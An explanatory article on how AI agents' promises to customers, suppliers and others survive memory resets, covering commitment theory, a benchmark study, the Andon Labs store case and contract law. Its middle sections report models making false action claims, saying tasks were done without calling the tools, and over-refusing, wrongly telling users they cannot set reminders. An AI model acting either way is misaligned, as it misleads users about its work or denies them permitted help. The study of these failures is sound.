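# Commitments AI agents make to people and counterparties that outlive a memory reset

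## What an agent's commitment is and what a memory reset leaves in place

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as email, payments or scheduling. Today's agents are usually built on a large language model. An agent's operator, the person or organisation that deploys it, can let it write to customers, buy from suppliers and settle prices without approving each step. As it does this work, the agent makes commitments. A commitment is an undertaking to a person, a firm or another agent (the counterparty) to do something, either at once or when a condition holds. It stands until someone performs it, the counterparty releases it, or something else ends it.

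Operators also reset agents. A memory reset deletes or replaces what an agent carries from earlier work. An operator may do this because of errors in the memory, a suspected attack, a privacy request or a change of software. The fresh instance has the same role but none of the earlier memory. The counterparties still have the emails, and some may already have spent money in reliance on them.

Suppose a small firm's purchasing agent also answers some of its customer mail. In one week the agent promises a customer a refund by Friday, orders 400 custom units from a supplier for $8,000, agrees to give a buyer a 12-month discount, and arranges to pay a freelancer for a weekly report. The firm resets the agent's memory before Friday.

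### Where an agent's state lives

An agent's memory is kept in several places, and a reset clears only some of them. One is the context window, which holds the model's instructions, the conversation so far and the results its tools have returned. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep state between tasks, describes the window as volatile working memory that vanishes when the call to the model ends. Another is stored memory, which consists of notes, files or a searchable database that the agent writes to and that the surrounding software later feeds back into the window. A note such as "refund due Friday" would be kept there, if the agent wrote one.

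The firm's business systems are a separate matter. Its order database, accounts, calendar and sent-mail folder may contain entries the agent made, but the firm would keep those systems if it had no agent at all. And then there is everything other people hold: the customer's inbox, the supplier's order book, the bank's ledger, what the freelancer remembers of the conversation. (The model's own weights, the numbers that training sets, seldom matter here, since everyday use does not normally change them.)

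A full memory reset clears the context window and the stored memory. It doesn't affect the business systems unless the operator wipes those too, and it can't change the supplier's order book. Even the data it is meant to erase may be only partly deleted. Ding and colleagues describe work in which deleted content survived in summaries, search indexes and other derived copies. They also cite a test in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but lost its source did worse than an empty one. A new instance that finds a leftover line about "our discount buyer" without the terms is in roughly that position.

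An agent can forget a commitment in ordinary use. Ding and colleagues note that developers usually build language-model agents to take one task, finish it and start clean. If such an agent emails a promise in the last step of a task, it no longer remembers it by the next one.

A related problem is that long jobs can outgrow the context window. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes two easily confused remedies. In compaction, the software summarises the earlier part of a conversation in place, and the same agent carries on with the shortened history. In a context reset, the software clears the window and starts a fresh agent, which gets a structured handoff file with the previous agent's state and the next steps. Anthropic turned to resets because an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up its work early as the window filled, and compaction alone did not fix this.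 Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the same episode as an example of how such workarounds become outdated as models improve.

With either technique, a counterparty needs the promise to be in the summary or the handoff file. The designers had other goals. InfoQ (2026) describes the reset-and-handoff design as a way to keep application-building coherent over sessions of several hours, and a handoff file written for that purpose lists unfinished code. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that much of the company's work on memory has gone into letting Claude choose what to keep. An agent choosing with its task in mind could easily drop a promise it wrote to a customer. A full memory reset goes further, leaving the agent with no summary or handoff file.

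### The form of a commitment

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which independently built programs deal with one another, have had a notation for such commitments since the 1990s. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defined a commitment as a relation C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x owes something to the creditor y, and the proposition p must become true for the commitment to be met. G is the group in which the commitment arises. It supplies the norms and handles disputes, as eBay would for a sale on its site. The debt need not be money, so someone who has promised a reply is also a debtor.

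Singh left time out for simplicity, and later work put it in. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, write the full form as ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩: debtor x owes creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless a release ρ ends it. (Their subject is the promise that nothing in an agent's tools or runtime could have carried out even when the agent made it. The purchasing agent's four were all feasible.)

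A commitment in this form has a life cycle. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, illustrates it with a buyer who commits to pay a seller if the goods arrive. In the case of the 400 units, the firm's commitment to pay is active and conditional until the supplier delivers. Delivery "detaches" the commitment, which means the firm now owes $8,000 unconditionally. Paying then satisfies the commitment, and never paying violates it. If the goods never come and the firm never pays, the commitment expires. None of these outcomes depends on what the agent has in memory.

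The example also shows why the condition must be written carefully. The order has to include a commitment to accept the units as well as one to pay for them. Otherwise, the fresh instance, knowing nothing of any order, might turn the delivery van away. Under a literal reading of the bare formula, there would then be no goods and no payment, so the commitment would expire and nobody would be at fault. The supplier would object, because it would be left with 400 units made to somebody else's specification.

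Singh lists six things that can happen to a commitment. Someone can create it, discharge it by bringing about what was promised, delegate it to a new debtor, or assign it to a new creditor. The debtor can also cancel it, subject to the group's policies, and the creditor or the group can release the debtor from it. All of these except discharge typically happen through communication. Deleting the debtor's record is not one of the six, and a reset communicates nothing to anyone, so on this account a memory reset does not change the status of any commitment.

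*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses this form, tracking commitments between agents through nine statuses, including agreed, detached, executing, discharged, violated, cancelled and released. A report of completion is not enough to discharge a commitment, because the party that delegated the work must first verify the evidence. After a reset, a fresh instance that finds "refund processed" in an old log has only such a report, and the bank statement would be better evidence.

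### Four kinds of commitment, and who still knows about them

The purchasing agent's week contains a promise, an order, a set of negotiated terms and an ongoing arrangement. All of them fit the form.

| Kind | Creditor | Condition | What the firm owes | Deadline | Who can release the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise (refund) | Customer | None | Pay the refund | Friday | Customer |
| Order (400 custom units) | Supplier | Supplier delivers the units as ordered | Accept them and pay $8,000 | Payment date in the order | Supplier |
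| Negotiated terms (discount) | Buyer | Buyer places an order within 12 months | Charge the lower price | Each sale in the 12 months | Buyer |
| Ongoing arrangement (reports) | Freelancer | Freelancer delivers that week's report | Pay for it | Every week until the arrangement ends | Freelancer |

The last column gives the simplest case, release by the creditor. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from this case. The table treats the firm as the debtor. Tang and colleagues instead treat the agent as the debtor, which suits a study of what agents say. Singh's framework permits either choice, because it lets a group such as a company count as a single agent made up of others. The notation does not settle whether a court would hold the firm to all four.

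Two of the rows each contain more than one commitment. In the order, the supplier owes the firm 400 units and the firm owes the supplier money, so a firm that forgets the order also forgets what it is owed. The freelancer's arrangement creates a new payment commitment every week. Singh's notation allows for this because a commitment can be about creating other commitments.

Negotiated terms raise the further question of whether the agent's words created a commitment at all. Singh points out in a later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, that this depends on convention. A stockbroker's price quote only reports the last known trade, while a merchant's is commonly an offer to sell at that price, good for perhaps 30 days between businesses and perhaps a minute for an airline ticket. A fresh instance that comes across the discount email therefore needs to know the trade's conventions as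 well as the email's wording.

After the reset, the new instance has no record of any of the four commitments. Its instructions describe the job but not last week's mail. The firm will know more about some commitments than others. The order probably left a trace in the purchasing system or on a company card, but the refund and the discount may be recorded only in the sent-mail folder, which no one on staff has read. The new instance could recover most of what was lost from that folder if it has access and a reason to look.

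Each counterparty knows the details of its own arrangement with the agent and nothing about the others. The customer is waiting for Friday. The supplier may have bought material and started cutting it. The buyer may have quoted its own customers prices based on the discount, and the freelancer may have turned down other work. None of them has any reason to know that the agent's memory was reset.

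The firm will also discover the four commitments at very different speeds. The freelancer's report arrives within the week, with an invoice, and the units are delivered to the loading bay. Nothing reveals the promised refund until the firm has missed the date. The discount could go unnoticed for eleven months, until the customer replies angrily to a full-price bill.

### Why the operator cannot simply switch it off

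An operator retiring an agent can act alone to revoke its passwords and access tokens and shut down its server, without depriving anyone outside of something they were owed. A commitment, however, is owed to a second party. Singh ties it to the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's idea of a claim. The customer's claim to the refund and the firm's commitment to pay it are the same relation seen from two sides. Revoking the agent's payment access stops the agent from paying but leaves the customer's claim in place, and by Saturday the firm has violated its commitment.

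This all assumes that a commitment can outlast the debtor's awareness of it, which is not true under every theory. One line of work, which Singh traces to Levesque, Cohen and Nunes in 1990, reduced commitments to mutual beliefs, where each side believes in the undertaking, believes that the other believes in it, and so on. Cristiano Castelfranchi, who otherwise shares much of Singh's outlook, required that debtor and creditor mutually know that the creditor wants the thing done. If a commitment consists of mutual belief, a memory reset destroys it, because the agent no longer holds its side of the belief.

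Singh argues that the mutual-belief view is wrong, and the arguments apply well to resets. If Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, the commitment holds whether or not either of them believes in it. Bianca may have made the offer only to keep Alessia from buying elsewhere, and Alessia may suspect this, but she can still complain if no camera comes. Mutual belief is also too fragile to be the basis of a commitment. A doubt at the hundredth level of "she believes that I believe" would end it, yet no one gets out of a sale that way in real life. Parties who exchange messages with unpredictable delays generally can't establish mutual belief at all, a known result in distributed computing, yet they make commitments constantly.

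Similarly, an agent can have a commitment without the matching goal. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a 100-seat plane is committed to every ticket holder but cannot have the goal of seating all of them. The fresh instance has no goal of paying the refund. On Singh's account, this makes payment less likely but does not change the debt.

These arguments concern how best to model dealings between independent parties. They do not show that a court would enforce the discount or that anyone does wrong by forgetting it. Singh's 1999 paper concedes that evidence can matter in practice, even where the definition does not require it. A professor who mails a student an offer of an assistantship is committed once the letter is in the post, but if the letter gets lost, the professor can escape the commitment, only because nobody else knows of it. In the firm's case, all the letters arrived. The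 later essay harshly criticizes engineers who think that an offer creates no liability so long as their software never labels it a commitment.

### What the research on always-on agents covers

Ding and colleagues sort what a persistent agent holds into three layers. "Object state" is what the agent carries forward, such as facts, preferences, skills and open tasks. The "governance envelope" is the information about what the agent may do with those items and how to repair them, namely permissions, sources, and deletion and rollback handles. "External commitments" are effects the agent has produced in the world, such as payments, sent messages and deleted files.

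That last label can mislead readers who know Singh's work, because commitment here has its database sense of something written and final. An undertaking that the firm has yet to perform belongs with "workflow and task commitments", inside object state. The refund therefore falls into two layers. The email that promised it is an external effect, and the note that it is still due is an open task. A reset deletes the note and leaves the email. The survey names two typical failures for open tasks: treating a finished task as still open and resuming one whose conditions have changed. After a reset, the agent makes the opposite mistake of assuming that nothing is open.

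Ding and colleagues coded 435 works, nearly all from 2023 to mid-2026, by which operations on state each one addressed. Of these, 269 addressed retrieving stored information and 200 addressed writing it. Only 27, about 6%, provided any mechanism for rollback, meaning the reversal of decisions or effects that a bad record caused, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Most of the search rounds specifically targeted rollback, deletion and similar topics, so the low figure is probably not due to the searchers neglecting them.

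Still, the count of 27 is imprecise. A second coder, working blind on 236 of the works, agreed with the first on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked for rollback, and the survey treats 27 as an estimate with a margin of several works. The comparison with retrieval would hold even if the count were three times as large. The count covers research works, so it doesn't show what share of deployed products can roll back. It also combines three abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow (taking a new action to make up for an earlier one), and undoing an effect in the outside world. The firm's counterparties would care about the last, which Ding and colleagues think is rarer than the total suggests.

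More rollback would not necessarily help the firm. Restoring the agent's memory from a backup might recover the useful note about the refund, but the email would still have been sent and the 400 units would still have been cut. Restoring can also do harm. The survey describes research on agents restored from a saved checkpoint, which tend to word their requests slightly differently the second time, so outside systems treat the requests as new and carry them out again. If the firm's backup dates from just before the purchase, the restored agent may well order another 400 units, for another $8,000.

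## Promises that no later instance will keep

Suppose Friday passes and the customer has no refund. The firm reset the agent that week, so the reset is the obvious suspect, but it may be innocent. The same unpaid refund can come about in four ways:

- The promise was impossible when the agent made it. The agent had no payment tool and no way to pass the request to anyone who did.
- The promise was possible, but the agent did nothing to make it happen. It could have scheduled the payment or opened a ticket for the accounts team, and it only wrote the email.
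- The agent did schedule the payment, and the reset deleted the scheduled job.
- The record survived the reset in a notes file or a ticket queue, and no instance of the agent opened it.

A promise can fail because a memory reset erased it, or because it was impossible or had no tool call behind it from the start. The customer can't tell these cases apart, but the firm needs to, because restoring a backup helps only if the reset erased something needed to keep the promise.

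### Testing whether a promise can be kept

Tang and colleagues concentrate on the failures that show up in the conversation itself. Their test takes the agent's configuration and asks whether any sequence of actions could carry out the promise when its condition holds and before its time runs out. If there is none, the promise is an empty commitment. The configuration consists of the agent's tools plus four facts about its runtime: whether it can act after its turn ends, whether it can schedule future actions, whether it keeps memory between sessions, and whether it can create obligations for other people. (A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a user's message and handing back control.)

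A promise can fail the test in three ways. In a capability failure, the agent has no means of performing the action, as when it promises to email a summary but has no email tool, or to remember something next time but has no memory. In a temporal failure, the action is due when the agent won't be running and nothing can wake it. In an agentive failure, the agent promises that somebody else will act but has no way to commit them. For example, an agent that says "a colleague will call you back" but cannot open a ticket has no way to let a colleague know about the call.

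Even when an agent is able to keep a promise, it still has to do something to carry it out. Tang and colleagues call a promise anchored if, in the same turn, the agent calls a tool that would carry it out, such as one that creates a reminder, writes to memory or opens a ticket. A promise that needed such a call and didn't get one is unanchored. The check is fairly loose because it covers only the kind of tool called, not the details of the call, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

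The agent may also claim to have already done something it hasn't. If it says "Done! Reminder set for 9 am" without setting a reminder, it has made a false action claim. This is probably worse for the user than an empty promise, since people don't usually follow up on a task they believe is finished.

The study leaves out some things that matter to the purchasing firm. It doesn't count promises that wait for the user's next message ("once you send the file, I'll review it") as failures, because the agent will be running again by then. It also covers only what an agent tells the person it is talking to. Text the agent drafts on someone's behalf doesn't count as its own promise, so the study would exclude an email ordering 400 units for the firm.

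### One reminder in three deployments

A user asks an agent at 10:00 on a Thursday for a reminder to pay the rent the next morning. The agent answers, "I'll remind you tomorrow."

If the agent has no tools, this is a temporal failure. The agent runs only when the user writes, so it will not be running at 9:00 on Friday. An honest agent would say it can't do this and perhaps suggest a phone alarm. Tang and colleagues call that a deferral and count it as a good outcome.

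An agent with a scheduler can keep a promise to remind a user on Friday by calling the reminder tool before it replies. The software will then notify the user on Friday even if the agent remembers nothing. If the agent doesn't make the call, the user gets no reminder, just as if there were no scheduler.

Suppose the agent has the scheduler and makes the call, but on Thursday afternoon the operator resets the agent in a way that also deletes pending jobs. The promise passes every check on Thursday morning, yet nothing happens on Friday. This is an ordinary broken promise rather than an empty one, because emptiness depends on the configuration when the promise is made. No checker that reads only Thursday morning's conversation could have caught it. Tang and colleagues tested no resets, so this case is an inference from their definitions.

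A scheduled reminder will still go off after a memory reset if it is stored somewhere the reset doesn't erase, such as a separate calendar service. Some scheduled jobs start the agent with an instruction instead of notifying the user directly. If one of these jobs survives the reset, the new instance has only that instruction to go on. "Remind the user to pay the rent" would still work, but "follow up on what we discussed" wouldn't.

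If an operator wipes the agent and its jobs every night, no reminder set for tomorrow can survive. A promise to send one then looks empty from the start, even if the agent made the tool call to schedule it. The checker as built would still pass the promise, because the four runtime facts don't include a reset schedule. An operator with such a schedule would have to add it as a fifth fact.

A promise to remember something is mostly a promise to keep a record of it. If an agent tells a user that it will keep a shellfish allergy in mind, deleting the stored note breaks that promise directly. There is no missed deadline to alert the user, who may find out only when the agent suggests a dish containing shellfish.

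### How often models make promises they cannot keep

To measure this, Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise. Of these, 93 were for reminders, and 50 each were for monitoring something, arranging a callback, delivering something later and remembering something for next time. They gave these requests to four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. All four are small by current standards, with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

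Each model ran in five setups. One had no tools, and another had only basic tools, such as a clock and a document search, that leave nothing behind when the turn ends. The other three each added one ability to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between sessions, or tickets that a human team acts on. In half of the runs, the model got no information about its runtime, which Tang and colleagues consider normal in real deployments. In the other half, a short paragraph accurately described the runtime. The model acted as either a general assistant or a support agent for a fictional utility company. The runs produced 23,440 replies, and all the tools were simulated.

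When the general assistant had no tools and no information about the runtime, 45.9% of its replies failed. Of all replies, 37.2% contained an empty commitment and 8.7% claimed an action that never happened. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3.

Tools helped, but each one removed only its own kind of failure. The failure rate was 32.8% with the basic tools, 28.8% with memory, 23.7% with tickets and 14.8% with a scheduler. Memory addresses forgetting, but it doesn't wake an agent up when a promise comes due. With memory, 59.5% of the promises the models volunteered were still temporal failures. The models also didn't use the memory reliably. In 10.4% of replies, they claimed to have done something lasting, typically saving a preference, without making the tool call needed to do it.

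Agents with access to a scheduler did not always call it when a promise required it. In Tang and colleagues' first count, 16.4% of feasible promises that needed a scheduler call lacked one. More than half of these were in replies that mainly asked the user for a detail, such as the reminder time. Excluding them lowered the figure to 7.6%. The rate was similar for memory (8.6%) and lower for tickets (2.3%).

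The support agent failed less often than the general assistant, in 30.6% of replies with no tools, but 27.3% of its promises were about what a colleague or the team would do, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant. An agent that answers a firm's customer mail has the same role, so after a reset its operator should probably look for promised callbacks as well as promised payments.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, did far better than the small models. It failed in 4.4% of replies with no tools and no information, and it made no false action claims in 5,860 replies. It mostly declined openly. Given a scheduler, it used the tool in 34.8% of replies, often asked a question before acting, and left 1.2% of its promises unanchored. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6.1 Sol also graded every reply, including its own, and ran at different settings from the small models. Still, the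 grading alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Operators of small, cheap models have the most to worry about.

To test the automatic checker, two people labelled 300 of the replies, including 100 that both labelled. They agreed almost perfectly on the outcome (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The checker agreed with them less well, at 0.70. It caught 92% of the failures they had marked, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures by their labels. Most of its mistakes were counting a polite refusal or a clarifying question as an empty promise. Tang and colleagues calculate that, even after removing every such false alarm, the 45.9% would still be at least 31.5%.

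The mix of requests is a bigger reason for caution about the headline figure, because just over half came from handwritten templates, which failed more often. With no tools and both roles counted, 51.7% of the template requests failed, compared with 26.2% of real voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of customer-support requests. Much of the difference comes from requests to remember something, which failed 82% of the time and were nearly all templates.

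In the past, people rarely asked chatbots to do something later. Tang and colleagues searched 49,368 chatbot replies from 2023 and 2024, when the assistants had no tools, and found about 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000. Human reviewers checked 49 of these and confirmed only 7, which lowers the estimate to roughly 0.4 per 1,000. So the benchmark measures how often models overpromise when asked to do something later, not how often they overpromise in general, though customers routinely make such requests of a firm's agent.

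### Three fixes and what they cost

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies and reported how often each made the model refuse something it could have done, which they call over-refusal. This figure is needed because a model that declined everything would otherwise look perfect.

The simplest remedy puts the runtime facts in the model's instructions, for example that it runs only when the user sends a message. A "capability card" adds rules to those facts: the model must call the scheduling tool immediately if the user wants something later, never promise what it hasn't scheduled, and admit when no tool can do the job. The third remedy doesn't change the instructions. The checker reads each finished reply, and if it finds a failure, the same model rewrites the reply before the user sees it. The table gives approximate rates for the general assistant, pooled over the four small models.

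| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 15% | 7% |
| State the facts | 25% | 15% | 9% |
| Capability card | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Check and rewrite | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Telling a model that it cannot act between messages nearly halves the failures when it has no way to act later, but makes no difference when it has a scheduler. Being told about this limit doesn't teach the model to call the scheduler. This suggests that simply telling an agent about its reset schedule may not work well, though the study didn't test that.

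The capability card works well when the agent has no tools, but it more than doubles refusals when the agent has a scheduler. The agent then tells users it can't set a reminder when it can. The card also didn't reduce unanchored promises, even though it directly orders the agent to call the scheduler.

Rewriting has the best numbers in the table, with two qualifications. The same checker picks the replies to rewrite and grades the results, so part of the improvement is built in. Also, the rewriting step leaves the turn's tool calls as they were. A user whose reminder the agent forgot to schedule gets an honest reply and still no reminder. (With memory instead of a scheduler, over-refusal rose by 5 percentage points.)

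Honest replies still help an operator who expects to reset an agent. A customer who hears "I can't arrange that" goes elsewhere or sets an alarm, and the new instance inherits one fewer promise it doesn't know about. But none of the three remedies protects a promise that the agent anchored properly and a reset then erased.

### Luna's forgotten handbook

The remaining case is a record that survives but goes unread. Researchers have begun to test this in the laboratory. Tang and colleagues point to two 2026 benchmarks, PM-Bench and TriggerBench, which check whether an agent that is still running later acts on an intention. A shop in San Francisco provides a less controlled example.

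Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by letting them run real businesses, opened Andon Market in April 2026. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Fortune (2026) reported that Luna chose the stock, set the hours and hired the staff, although Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Perrigo (2026) covered what happened next for TIME in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*.

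Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before hiring a worker, according to a summary of a Decoder article on the Japanese site TechFeed. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, including one worked alone, when the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna did not apply the policy. Andon Labs attributes this to the handbook having "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

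The policy was still in storage. Someone at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna found them. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), which draws on a Business Insider interview with the company, reports that months passed between writing the policy and looking it up. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

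The accounts differ on how complete the lapse was. The Star describes a manager that routinely forgave lateness, and TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals. The Next Web and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* both describe months of escalating warnings and extra training, which sounds more like a manager following a policy. If Luna was giving those warnings under its own rules, it had lost the text of the handbook but kept some of its substance. The Star identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web identifies it as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

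The dismissal is weak evidence of how the handbook affected Luna once Luna had it back. Luna's first recommendation after rereading it was only a formal warning. A Chinese summary of the TIME story, 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), adds that Luna moved to dismissal after Andon Labs staff said they had already spoken to the worker formally, without result. The request to think about the worker's fit was also a hint. Andon Labs acknowledges that Luna "needed a nudge from us" in a passage quoted by Pirate Wires (2026).

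The retrieval is better evidence. A search found the handbook, but Luna had not run that search unprompted through weeks of late arrivals. This one case shows that an agent can fail to consult its own written rule even without a reset, so a surviving record doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. It doesn't show how often this happens, and Andon Labs, whose business is finding such failures, had a strong incentive to notice and publicise this one. The company does regard the failure as typical. TechFeed reports its view that current agents follow direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting on their own initiative. Andon Labs also replayed the scenario with other leading models, and The Star reports that the most advanced would have reached the same decision. That is evidence about the decision to dismiss, but much weaker evidence about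 whether those models would have looked for the handbook.

A handbook is also not quite a promise to a counterparty. The closest it comes is requiring a written warning before dismissal, and forgetting the rules mostly helped this employee. Luna's customers had more reason to complain. Moneywise reports that Luna "routinely overpromised", and The Next Web describes two doctors who spent about two weeks in June trying to buy a pair of mugs by email, facing broken payment links, contradictory instructions and occasional silence. An outsider cannot tell which silences came from a lost record, an unread one or a reply that the agent never arranged to send.

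Luna got its handbook back because somebody at Andon Labs knew it existed and asked for it. But perhaps nobody at the purchasing firm knows to ask about the refund.

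## When the law holds the operator to what its agent agreed

Suppose the customer writes again the following week and attaches the agent's email, and someone at the firm replies that the agent has no record of any refund. That reply carries little legal weight. Whether the firm is bound depends on the kind of undertaking the email contained, whether the law treats the agent's words as the firm's own, and whether the firm has a defence such as an obvious mistake. The reset mostly affects what each side can prove. No court appears to have ruled on a memory reset, so this conclusion rests on general rules and on cases about software that had not been reset.

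### What the four undertakings amount to in law

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a promise generally binds only if the other side gave or promised something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. A promise made for nothing in return is gratuitous, and whoever made it can usually go back on it.

If the agent offered the refund as goodwill over a late parcel, the promise was gratuitous. If the customer agreed to drop a complaint in return, that agreement is consideration and the two sides have a contract. If the goods were faulty, the customer may already have had a right to the money under sales law, in which case the firm would owe it even if the agent had never written.

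Under the American doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court may enforce even a promise made for nothing in return if the promisor should have expected the other side to act on it, the other side did, and refusing to enforce it would be unjust. A customer who bought a replacement because the agent had promised a refund could make this argument, though it would not be a strong one if the replacement was cheap.

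The discount is probably a standing offer, because the buyer got a lower price for 12 months but, as far as anyone knows, did not promise to buy anything. Each order accepts the offer and makes a separate contract at the lower price, and the firm can withdraw the discount for orders it hasn't yet received. If the buyer did promise a minimum volume, the discount is a term of a concluded contract and the firm is bound by it.

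An offer ends when the other side rejects it, when its time runs out, or when news of its withdrawal reaches the other side. It also ends if the person who made it dies or loses legal capacity. Of these, losing capacity is most like a memory reset, but resetting the agent does not end the offer, because the firm made it and is still in business. A reset does not withdraw the offer either, since it sends the buyer no message. A buyer who orders in month eleven, having heard nothing, can insist on the discount.

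The order for 400 custom units is the clearest case. Both sides made promises, so there is a contract as soon as the supplier accepts. American law normally requires a signed writing for a sale of goods at $500 or more, and the agent's email can serve as one. Even without the email, no writing is needed once the seller has made a substantial start on goods that are made specially for one buyer and that it could not readily sell to others.

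The freelancer has a continuing contract. If it has no end date, either side can usually end it by giving reasonable notice. Until the firm ends the contract, it owes the freelancer for every report delivered.

Countries differ most on the weaker undertakings:

| | United States | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise with nothing in return | Usually unenforceable, but reliance can make it binding | Unenforceable unless made by deed; reliance usually helps only as a defence | Needs no consideration, but a promise of a gift needs a notary |
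| Offer that states how long it will stay open | Usually revocable, but a merchant's signed offer on goods binds for the stated time, up to three months | Revocable unless the other side gave something for the extra time | Binds for the stated time unless the offer excludes this |

The United Nations convention on international sales of goods is closer to the German rule, because an offer that fixes a time for acceptance cannot be revoked before that time. The United States and Germany have joined the convention, but the United Kingdom has not. A buyer in Munich might therefore hold the American firm to the full 12 months, while a buyer in Ohio could count on only three.

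### How the agent's words become the firm's

A generation ago, American legislatures passed laws on contracts made by software. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without human review at the time. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act therefore removes one objection to the contract but leaves the main question, whose act it was, to other law.

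Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has enacted, two electronic agents can form a contract, or one can form a contract with a person, even if no individual knew of the terms. An email is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and under the official commentary, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. The drafters had simple programs in mind, but they acknowledged in the commentary that software might one day act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

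In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted newer rules, written with AI in mind, as the Model Law on Automated Contracting. It published the text with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The law covers systems whether or not they are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action something was. If they haven't, the action is treated as that of the person who used the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone is not enough to deny this. Under article 10, a party generally can't escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule merely because it used an automated system.

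The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that more than 100 jurisdictions, including every Canadian one, have adopted its predecessor, UNCITRAL's original e-commerce law, and that a new Commonwealth text is meant to speed up adoption of the later laws. None of the Model Law's ten articles deals with an operator that later deletes the system's memory.

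Under all of these texts, the agent's purchase of the 400 units is the firm's, because the firm used the agent to buy things.

### Whether software is a tool or something like an employee

Cases are harder when the agent went beyond its instructions. Suppose the firm told its agent to give discounts of no more than 5%, and the agent gave the buyer 12%. Lawyers disagree about how to analyse this.

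One view is that a computer program cannot be an agent in law and is only a tool of whoever uses it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American case law but not a statute, takes this view in its commentary. On this view, the discount email is the firm's own email, and the 5% limit was an internal matter for the firm. The firm can escape the commitment only under the rules that cover its own errors, such as the doctrine of mistake.

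The other view borrows from the law of employees and other human agents. The principal (the person for whom an agent in law acts) answers for an agreement in three situations. One is when the agent had actual authority, which comes from what the principal told it or led it to believe. Our purchasing agent had actual authority for 5% and none for 12%. Another is when the agent had apparent authority, which depends on what the principal led the other side reasonably to believe. The firm gave its agent a sales mailbox, put the company's name under the messages and let it quote prices for months, so a buyer who had never seen the limit could well think the agent was allowed to agree to 12%. The agent's own assurances are not enough. If the agent writes "I am authorised to give you 60% off", the buyer still has to point to something the firm did.

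The third route is ratification, in which the principal approves an unauthorised deal afterwards and becomes bound as if it had authorised the deal from the start. A principal can ratify by conduct. A firm that learns of the order, keeps the 400 units and starts using them has ratified it, and can't keep the units while rejecting the price. But ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts. A firm whose agent's memory has been wiped may go on charging the lower price for months because its billing system is set to, without anyone knowing why. Until somebody reads the emails, those charges are poor evidence that the firm approved 12 months at 12%.

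The argument for the second view is that a language model exercises something like judgement. Its operator neither writes nor foresees each message, so it resembles an employee more than a vending machine, and the rules of authority were made for employees who overstep. Those rules also protect operators, because nobody can reasonably believe that a firm would authorise just anything. The argument against is that an agent in law is a person with duties and, usually, some money. A human who falsely claims authority can be liable to the person they misled. Software can't pay, so if an operator could say that its software had exceeded its authority, the customer might have no one to claim against.

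In most disputes, the choice matters less than people debating it suggest, because either way a court will ask what the other side could reasonably have believed.

### Two rulings

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's words is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online small-claims body. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a traveller could fly first and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced rate within days, but did not receive it. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

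Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member said this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, though many accounts attribute that claim to the airline itself. He called it "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was just part of the website, all of which was the airline's responsibility. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

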